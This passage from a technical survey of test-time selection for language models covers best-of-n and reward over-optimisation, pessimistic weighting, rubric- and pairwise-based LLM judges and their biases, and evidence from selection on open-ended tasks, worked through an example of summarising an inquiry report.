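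Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow this way in some cases. Whatever $n$ the developer chooses, there is a case where best-of-n loses about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while a better method could keep the loss to about $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, best-of-n loses about 0.01 and the better method about 0.001. This happens because a large $n$ helps find rare answers but also gives the scorer's rare mistakes more influence.

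Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, separates the two jobs. A new setting, $\beta$, controls how much the method trusts high scores. (It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the curve above.) The method works as follows:

1. Sample $n$ answers and score them.
2. Find a cut-off $\lambda$ such that the average of $\max(0, (r-\lambda)/\beta)$ over the answers is 1, where $r$ is an answer's score.
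3. Use $\max(0, (r-\lambda)/\beta)$ as the weight of each answer. Answers at or below the cut-off get no weight.
4. Go through a second set of samples in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

For example, if four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 and $\beta = 0.2$, the cut-off is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the top answer gets three times the weight of the next one. With $\beta = 0.1$, only the top answer has any weight.

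When scores run from 0 to 1, the weights can make an answer at most $1 + 1/\beta$ times as likely, however many samples the program draws. This limit protects against rare errors. Here is what the method would return in the example with the bad 1%, given plenty of samples.

| $\beta$ | Good | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 76% | 0% | 24% |

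With $\beta = 0.05$, the method beats the 83% that best-of-n reaches at its peak, and its performance doesn't fall as samples are added. But if $\beta$ is too large, the method is too cautious and returns many mediocre answers, and if $\beta$ is 0.002 or below, it returns only bad ones. The best value of $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which a developer usually doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with several generators and reward models. The table shows each method's percentage lift in accuracy over a single sample for one generator, Phi-3-Mini, on the GSM8K maths problems. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples, and the pessimistic method used the best value of $\beta$ they tried.

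| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Only the first difference is clearly larger than the reported uncertainty. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n was worse than not selecting at all, and the pessimistic method prevented that loss. With the better reward models, best-of-n caused little such loss. The comparison also gives the pessimistic method an advantage, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but not $n$.

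The theory helps explain the small gains, because best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is already close to the best possible when answers are either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues expect larger differences where quality comes in degrees, or where the reasoning counts as well as the final answer, but they did not test this thoroughly.

### The shape of the high scores

How cautious a method should be may also depend on the prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) calls the scores for a prompt heavy-tailed if many of the model's answers score close to the maximum, and light-tailed if very few do. It uses scores between 0 and 1 and models the share of answers within $u$ of the maximum as $u^{1/\kappa}$. Under this formula, 56% of answers score above 0.9 when $\kappa = 4$, but only 0.01% do when $\kappa = 0.25$.

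They find that cautious selection works better when scores have a heavy tail, meaning that many answers already score near the maximum. A slightly higher score then adds little, and the main danger is choosing an answer the scorer has overrated. Bold selection works better when the tail is light and high scores are very rare, because a cautious method hardly ever selects those answers and misses most of the possible gain.

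Their method estimates $\kappa$ separately for each prompt from the highest scores in the sample. It then chooses a rule between the bolder soft best-of-n and the pessimistic weighting. The researchers tested it on maths and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-n's accuracy typically rose and then fell while its scores kept rising. The pessimistic method avoided the fall but often stopped improving early. The adaptive method also avoided it and generally reached a higher accuracy.

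The estimate of $\kappa$ can be unreliable with fewer than 50 samples, or when the scores form several separate groups. A more basic limit is that the method uses only the scores. In the example with the bad 1%, the distribution of scores would be the same whether the top group were the scorer's worst mistakes or the generator's best answers. The shape of the distribution can suggest how much there is to gain or lose from a high score, but finding out whether the score is right takes other evidence.

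### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to use fewer samples. It needs no new scorer, saves computation, and would have avoided most of the damage in the examples above. But a small $n$ also misses rare good answers, and the best $n$ varies by prompt. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know in advance where the decline starts for a particular prompt.

A developer can instead discourage answers that the generator would rarely write. Soft best-of-n and the pessimistic method both do this indirectly, by limiting how much the scores can change the generator's usual probabilities. Both help most when the reward model is poor. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, adding a penalty on KL divergence worked no better than stopping the training earlier, although they warn that this could depend on their settings. Huang and colleagues prove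 that a KL penalty of any strength can fail to give the best guarantee, so they use a measure that penalizes large changes in probability more heavily. Any such penalty also makes it harder to select an excellent answer that the generator rarely writes.

Using several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a second scorer gives low scores to half of the bad answers that the first one overrates in our example, and the program uses the lower of the two scores. Then 0.5% of answers are bad and highly rated, and with 100 samples the chance of a good answer rises from 37% to 61%. With 1,000 samples it is still below 1%. If both scorers overrate the same answers, perhaps because they were trained on similar data, the second one doesn't help. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that combined reward models "mitigate but do not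 eliminate" the problem.

Better tests reduce these errors. If an extra set of tests catches four out of five of the wrong programs that passed the first set, $f$ falls from 5% to 1%, and the ceiling in the first example rises from 69% to 92%. *T1* (2025) uses tools to filter out wrong solutions in this way before choosing among the rest. It also proves that best-of-n becomes more accurate when the scorer is better at recognising wrong answers, but only for a generator with two equally likely outputs. The proof supports better checking in general, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be on a real task.

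Stronger tests can have errors too. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* excludes 28 MBPP+ tasks because every program that passed the original tests failed the larger set, mainly because the larger set compared very large numbers incorrectly. On those tasks, a search that sampled until something passed would have run forever or returned a wrong program that happened to pass.

### Looking for the decline

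A developer can check whether selection is still helping by plotting the average score of the selected answers against the number of samples, alongside a measure of quality that was not used to select them. If the score rises while the other measure falls, the search is over-optimising the score. The independent measure could be whether a maths answer matches the known one, or whether code passes a set of tests kept aside.

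The developer doesn't have to run the whole procedure again for each number of samples. One large pool of answers is enough, because it is possible to calculate how often each answer would win in a random group of $n$. If the pool has $N$ answers, ranked from the lowest score to the highest without ties, the answer in position $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

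In a pool of 10 with groups of 3, the top answer wins 30% of the time, the second 23% and the third 17.5%. The expected quality for best-of-3 is the sum of each answer's independently measured quality times its chance of winning. The same pool can provide estimates for every other $n$ up to 10. Estimates for $n$ close to the pool size are unreliable because they depend on only a few answers.

The independent measure also has to detect the scorer's mistakes. If the HumanEval experiment had used the original tests both to select programs and to judge them, every selected program would have counted as correct, including the one that rounded decimals down to integers.

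## Setting a success criterion for open-ended tasks

Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists the conditions a problem must meet before a computer can solve it by search. The problem must have a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must be able to represent the starting state, the goal, the states in between and the moves that connect them. If the moves act on the real world, the representation must predict their effects accurately. All of this must take a practical amount of computation. Simon calls a problem that meets these conditions well structured and any other problem ill structured.

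The condition about computation makes it hard to separate well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. The rules of chess define a perfect move, but no computer can work one out in most positions, so Simon doubted that even chess was fully well structured. His main example of an ill-structured problem was an architect designing a house. The architect starts with a budget and a few wishes, and more requirements come up as the design takes shape. At any moment the architect is working on a small problem with a fairly clear goal, but the list of goals keeps changing.

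Someone reading a one-page summary of an inquiry report may not realise that it should say who ignored the warnings until they see a draft that leaves this out. Simon argued that most real problems are ill structured at first and become well structured when someone prepares them for a solver. For a search with a language model, most of that preparation is writing the success criterion.

### Why a test may be missing

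An open-ended task can lack a usable test for several reasons, and they need different remedies.

- **Checking is expensive.** The test mentioned earlier, whether typical readers can answer ten set questions after reading the page, is clear, but nobody will recruit readers for each of 64 drafts. The developer can test a few drafts on people and use the results to find out how well a cheaper scorer predicts them.
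- **The definition is incomplete.** The page must have at most 500 words and its figures must match the report, but nobody has written down what makes one such page better than another. The developer can write down more of the definition or have a judge compare the pages directly.
- **People disagree.** A minister may want the recommendations, while injured passengers want to know who was at fault. A more accurate judge wouldn't help here, because there is no single right answer for it to predict. Someone has to decide whose needs the page should serve.

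### Checks that every draft must pass

A criterion for the summary can start with hard checks, which are pass/fail tests that reject a draft whatever its other merits. A program can count the words, find each quotation in the report, and check that every figure appears there too. A draft would still pass the last check if it gave the right sum of money but attributed it to the wrong company.

Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, recommend reserving hard checks for requirements that nothing else can make up for. Candidates that pass all of them then get softer scores $p_v$ between 0 and 1, which the program combines as

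$$\sum_v w_v \log p_v,$$

where $w_v$ is the weight of score $v$. The logarithm penalises a serious weakness heavily. With equal weights, a draft that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for readability loses to one that scores 0.4 for both, although its average is higher.

The experiments tested the method with 11 generators on code, question answering and robot planning. The table shows some of the results with eight candidates per task. A program counts as successful if it is correct and secure, and an answer counts as successful if it is correct and supported by the supplied documents.

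| Task and generator | First sample | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 63.0% | 75.0% |
| Secure code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Answers from documents, gpt-oss-20B | 58.0% | 79.0% |
| Answers from documents, Phi-4 | 73.5% | 71.3% |

Selection helped most where the first sample was often bad. There were only 25 coding tasks and 50 questions, so the small differences mean little.

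If no candidate passes, the program returns nothing, which happened on 16% of the coding tasks with Qwen3-Coder. Telling the generator which checks had failed and letting it revise once cut this to 4% and raised the success rate from 75% to 85%. The same would work for a summary, since feedback such as "the figure in line 4 is not in the report" is easy to act on.

### A weighted rubric

Several drafts will usually pass the hard checks. A rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, can then rank them. Here is a short rubric for the summary.

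| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the inquiry's main finding | 5 |
| Gives the most urgent recommendation | 3 |
| Explains what the operator knew before the accident | 2 |
| Blames someone whom the inquiry cleared | −4 |

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to turn such a list into a score. An LLM judge decides whether the draft meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the total positive points available. A draft that meets the first two criteria scores 8/10. One that meets the first and third but also blames the wrong person scores 3/10.

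*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses scores of this kind to train models on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, it reports relative gains of up to about 30% over training on a judge's single overall score.

The weights can decide which draft wins. Suppose one draft scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for readability, and another scores 6 and 9.

| Weights (accuracy, readability) | Accurate draft | Readable draft | Winner |
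|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 7.8 | 6.9 | Accurate |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 6.2 | 8.1 | Readable |

The winning draft changes when the weight on accuracy passes 4/7, or about 0.57. The right weights depend on what the summary is for, so more careful grading wouldn't settle them. A press officer and a safety engineer could agree on all four scores and still choose different drafts.

In practice, weights often matter less than this. Ramesh and Huang had a language model choose weights for each task, and equal weights did about as well. After the hard checks removed the broken candidates, the rest had such similar soft scores that changing the weights rarely changed the winner. Weights matter when drafts make different trade-offs, as in the table, but drafts from a single model often make similar ones. Adding criteria can also make the choice worse. On 150 programming problems, programs chosen for passing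 the most visible tests scored 67.6% on hidden tests, while those chosen for code quality and structure as well scored 65.6%.

A criterion can be too vague to apply consistently. "Is balanced" will divide judges more than "names the operator". Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use this to clean up a rubric. Several judges apply each criterion to $n$ answers, and if they all agree on $a$ of them, the criterion gets a score of

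$$\frac{a+1}{n+2}.$$

A criterion with agreement on 18 of 20 answers scores 0.86, and one with agreement on 14 of 20 scores 0.68. A cut-off of 0.8 would keep the first and drop the second.

On a set of legal tasks, this raised the judges' agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743, measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The method needs at least three judges. It also makes the test easier, and some of the criteria that divide judges may matter most. If the rubric for the summary dropped "is balanced", judges would score more consistently but would no longer mark down a one-sided page.

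Chen and colleagues also vary the weights by type of task. For example, when an answer is meant to support a decision, whether it can be acted on counts five times as much as other criteria. When they assigned 30% of the tasks to the wrong type, the gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 94.9 to 84.0 points. This shows that the weights affect the results, but a wider gap isn't evidence that the weights are right.

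### Comparing drafts in pairs

Choosing the better of two summaries is often easier than scoring each one. A judge may give two drafts 7 out of 10 each and still clearly prefer one when it reads them side by side.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, combine pairwise comparison with a rubric. Their system, OpenRS, works as follows:

1. The judge lists the important differences between two answers.
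2. It writes weighted criteria that address those differences, following general guidelines that the developers prepared in advance.
3. For each criterion, it gives a verdict from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better).
4. A program takes the weighted average of the verdicts. Separate pass/fail checks cover requirements such as length and format.

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the verdicts are 2, −1 and 0, the weighted average is (10 − 3)/10 = 0.7 in favour of the first answer.

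On four benchmarks where the better answer was known or people had stated a preference, OpenRS picked it 89.4% of the time on average. The same judge reached 86.1% when it scored each answer separately, and 87.5% when it compared answers without listing their differences. These results support pairwise comparison for predicting preferences. However, Jia and colleagues used OpenRS to train models, not to choose among many answers to one prompt.

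Pairwise comparisons, unlike numerical scores, may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three readers rank three drafts, the first preferring A, then B, then C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority preference doesn't identify a best draft.

| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
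|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | A | B | C |
| Journalist | B | C | A |
| Passenger | C | A | B |

Two of the three readers prefer draft A to draft B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each draft loses to another, so none of them is best. In a knockout tournament, the winner would depend on which drafts were compared first. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C, but if B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. A single judge could also produce a cycle like this if it used different criteria for each pair.

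Weighted scores avoid cycles because each draft gets a single number, but that number can hide disagreement between readers that a cycle would reveal. Someone must also choose the weights, which means deciding how much each reader's wishes count.

With many drafts, comparing every pair takes too long, and a tournament needs fewer comparisons. Google's AI co-scientist, which *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025) describes, uses one to rank research ideas. Several agents based on the Gemini model propose hypotheses, review them and compare them in pairs, with a simulated debate for the leading ones. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as chess players do, and gains points when it wins. If the ratings are $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

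$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to about 76%. In the cycle above, each draft wins once and loses once, and the ratings would end up almost equal. Someone who saw only the ratings would take the drafts to be equally good.

The developers tested the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers, and higher-rated answers were right more often. Research ideas have no known answers to check against, so laboratories tested a few of them in experiments. Some drugs that the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. These results are evidence for those drugs, but they don't show how well the tournament ranks ideas in general, because experts helped to choose which ideas to test and nobody tested a comparable set of low-rated ones.

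### Checking one claim at a time

Many answers can't be checked reliably as a whole, but some of their parts can be checked fairly well. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses these partial checks to choose among candidate answers. Its program extracts claims from all the candidates and records which candidates assert, deny or don't mention each claim. It then uses a limited checking budget on the claims most likely to change the choice.

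Suppose two drafts of the summary say the operator received three warnings, and a third says two. Checking the inquiry report once changes the scores of all three drafts. If every draft said three, the check would still help decide whether to publish any of them, but not which one to choose.

Sharing checks between candidates can, in theory, save a lot of work. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes/no claims, six checks of single claims identify the correct candidate. A program that can only check whole candidates needs 60 checks to have more than a 95% chance of picking the correct one.

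The practical gains were small. On four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidate answers per question, the method beat a majority vote by between 0.26 and 0.58 percentage points, and on two of the sets the difference could have been due to chance. The theory assumes accurate checks, but the checks were poor. When a vision model checked single claims, it scored 0.50 to 0.54 at separating good candidates from bad ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.61 to 0.72 when it judged whole answers, but each judgement used half the budget. On the set with the hardest questions, the vote got 1,333 questions wrong, and 706 of those had no correct candidate to select.

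The method should work better on an inquiry report than on a medical image, because looking up a number in a text is more reliable than interpreting a scan. It is unlikely to detect an omission unless another draft includes the missing fact.

### Recasting the task as a computable score

Another approach is to replace the original task with one that a program can score. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) requires the user to supply a program that runs any proposed solution and returns one or more numerical scores. Language models suggest changes to existing solutions, the program scores the new versions, and AlphaEvolve keeps a varied set of good solutions to modify further.

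How much the score leaves out depends on the task. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known before. If the aim is to use as few multiplications as possible, counting them leaves nothing out. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google says the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. The score for this rule came from simulations of past workloads. Google chose the rule partly because engineers could understand it and correct it when something went wrong, which the score did not measure.

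A developer could set a success criterion for the summary by having a language model read only the summary and answer ten questions about the inquiry. The score is the number of correct answers. It takes little computation and reflects the summary's purpose better than a vague mark out of ten. But a search for high scores would favour a summary that lists the ten answers and omits everything else, including an eleventh fact that readers need. Testing the summary on a second set of questions that the search didn't use would expose this problem, but it wouldn't show whether the text is fair or pleasant to read.

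When the developer sees this and adds a requirement, the criterion changes in the way Simon described. It may be more useful to run several searches, reading the highest-scoring answers and revising the criterion after each one, than to run one long search with the first criterion.

### Biases of LLM judges

Most of these methods need an LLM judge, and judges respond to features that have little to do with quality, such as the order of the answers. Jia and colleagues had the judge read every pair in both orders, recorded a preference only if the two verdicts agreed, and otherwise counted the pair as a tie. This doubles the work but prevents position alone from deciding a winner.

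A criterion's position within a rubric can matter as well. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared asking a judge about one criterion at a time with asking about all of them in one request. With a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, the single request produced more favourable verdicts, especially for criteria early or in the middle of the list. In one experiment with science questions, it raised the share of answer pairs with tied scores from 26.3% to 63.6%, leaving a selection program unable to rank most pairs by score. With a larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the share rose from 28.9% to 35.9%.

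Length and style are harder to handle, because a longer answer is sometimes better. RM-Bench tests this with pairs of answers in which the better one may be shorter or more plainly formatted. The reward models that Jia and colleagues list score between 68.3% and 92.8% on it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 26 million preferences scored 82.6%, while OpenRS scored 92.4% with an untrained judge built on the same base model. Making the judge state its criteria seems to reduce the influence of length and style on its judgments.

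LLM judges also tend to be lenient. In Chen and colleagues' legal tasks, people found that answers met 47.1% of the criteria, while the LLM judges' figures ranged from 55.6% to 62.9%. Leniency does little harm if the program only ranks drafts, since it raises all the scores. It matters a lot for a pass mark, because a developer who requires 8 out of 10 from a lenient judge may accept pages that people would give 6.

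### Separating selection from grading

A developer shouldn't use the same judge to select an answer and to measure whether selection worked. Suppose a model writes 20 summaries that are all worth exactly 7 out of 10, and the judge's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.56, the figure from the coherence scores described earlier. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 8.05 on average. The developer would see a gain of about one point, although the chosen summary is no better than the others.

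Having the judge grade the winner again would remove this illusion, because the new score has its own random error, but it wouldn't remove a consistent bias. A judge that overrates long answers will choose a long one and then overrate it again. A different model helps only if it has different biases, and Ramesh and Huang cite evidence that judges prefer answers from their own model family. Two different models with the same rubric will both miss whatever the rubric leaves out. The most convincing check is to have people who did not write the rubric read the selected pages alongside ordinary single samples, without knowing which are which.

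Ramesh and Huang apply a similar rule earlier in the process: the model that writes the candidates should not choose the criteria or the weights, since it may fail to look for its own mistakes. Their results do not support the rule, as three of the four generators did better on secure code when they chose the weights themselves. But the differences were small and the weights had little effect in that experiment, so it was a poor test of the rule.

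### A vote among open-ended answers

Few studies have directly tested whether sampling and selection improve open-ended answers. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) extends majority vote to free text, without using a judge to select the answer. The program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups answers with similar meanings, and returns the most central answer in the largest group. For maths problems, it groups the final answers instead.

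The experiment used up to 64 samples on 120 open-ended prompts (such as "Should I buy a horse?"), 80 questions with longer factual answers, and 50 maths problems. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the selected text from 1 to 10. The table gives the result for the number of samples that worked best, averaged over two runs.

| Generator | Open-ended, one sample | Open-ended, vote | Maths, one sample | Maths, vote |
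|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.62 | 7.91 | 59% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.83 | 8.12 | 23% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.92 | 8.10 | 19% | 29% |

The gains on open-ended tasks are at most 0.3 points, and they are slightly overstated because the table uses whichever number of samples scored best on the same prompts. On the factual questions, the vote made no measurable difference for Qwen, the main model. In a larger test with 200 maths problems, the vote raised Qwen's accuracy from 59% to 67.5%.

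The judge ranked answers much as people did. Two of the researchers scored 100 open-ended answers without seeing the judge's scores, and the rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.79 (1 would be the same order). The two researchers agreed with each other slightly less, at 0.73. The judge's scores were about 1.6 points higher than theirs. The answers covered the full range of quality, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the judge can separate answers of similar quality.

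Ahmed and Elafifi attribute the small gains to a lack of variety. On a typical open-ended prompt, 97% of Qwen's samples fell into one group. The figure was 38% for the version of the model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, but its answers were much worse. Raising the temperature to 1.5 didn't help either, because it lowered the quality of a single answer by 0.81 points and the vote recovered only 0.17.

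This explains why a vote can barely separate the answers, but it doesn't show that they are equally good. A vote returns the most typical answer, and the best answer may be unusual. Similarly worded answers can also differ in important ways, such as whether a summary names the operator. The researchers would have had to score all 64 samples and compare the best with the average to find out whether any was much better. They did find that choosing the longest answer was no better than taking a single sample.

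### Selection by a judge with a rubric

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a judge looked for the best answer instead of the most typical one, and the gains were much larger. Zhang and colleagues used 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote up to 40 answers per question. The judge, either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B, used the rubric to give each answer an overall score from 0 to 100. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the selected answer on every criterion.

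The selected answers beat a single sample in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and number of samples. The average gain was 7.8 points on a 100-point scale with 4 samples and 17.2 with 40. The average quality of the samples hardly changed as their number grew, so the gain came from choosing among answers that differed in quality under the rubric.

They also tested revision. The judge used the rubric to pick one to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight, then wrote advice without seeing the rubric, and the generator revised its answer once. Revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

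The selector and the grader were different models, but they used the same rubric. The study therefore shows that a judge can find answers that do well on a particular list of criteria, and the value of that result depends on the quality of the list. The study did not directly compare these gains with human preferences. It measured judges' accuracy against the majority vote of three models, one of which was the grader.

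The rubric also gives the judge information that the generator lacks. A rubric for a medical question may state which symptom the answer should mention, which makes it partly an answer key. Someone who asks a new question rarely has such a rubric. For the inquiry summary, a person or a model would first have to write one from the report, and any important finding missing from the rubric would not count in the selection.

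The two studies are therefore compatible. Ahmed and Elafifi used general prompts and looked for agreement without specifying what a good answer should contain, whereas Zhang and colleagues used specialised questions and told the judge what to look for. An experiment that ran both selection methods on the same answers and had people grade the selected ones would show how much of the difference comes from the rubric.

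### Tree search on open-ended tasks

Wei and colleagues report that tree search typically gains 10–40% in mathematics and programming over always taking the most likely token. They found that it usually helps little on open-ended tasks where nothing can verify the answer.

Zhang and colleagues' beam search results seem to contradict this. At each step, the judge used the rubric to estimate how good each unfinished answer could become. The table shows the final grades with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the better of the two judges.

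| Generator and subject | One answer | 4 continuations, keep 1 | 20 continuations, keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | 41.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | 38.1 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | 45.7 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | 53.0 | 66.0 |

Search helped in three of the four rows and improved with a larger budget in all of them. But in the science row for Llama, even the largest search did no better than a single answer, and with the other judge the smallest search scored 14.6 points lower than a single answer. Best-of-n never did worse than a single answer in the same study. This fits the earlier finding that scoring unfinished answers gives a judge more chances to discard a good one.

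The results do not refute the survey, because the judge used a detailed rubric for each question at every step, which supplied part of the check that open-ended tasks normally lack. A task without a rubric is closer to the situation Wei and colleagues describe. For the inquiry summary, it makes sense to try best-of-n on complete drafts first, because omissions can be seen only in a finished page.
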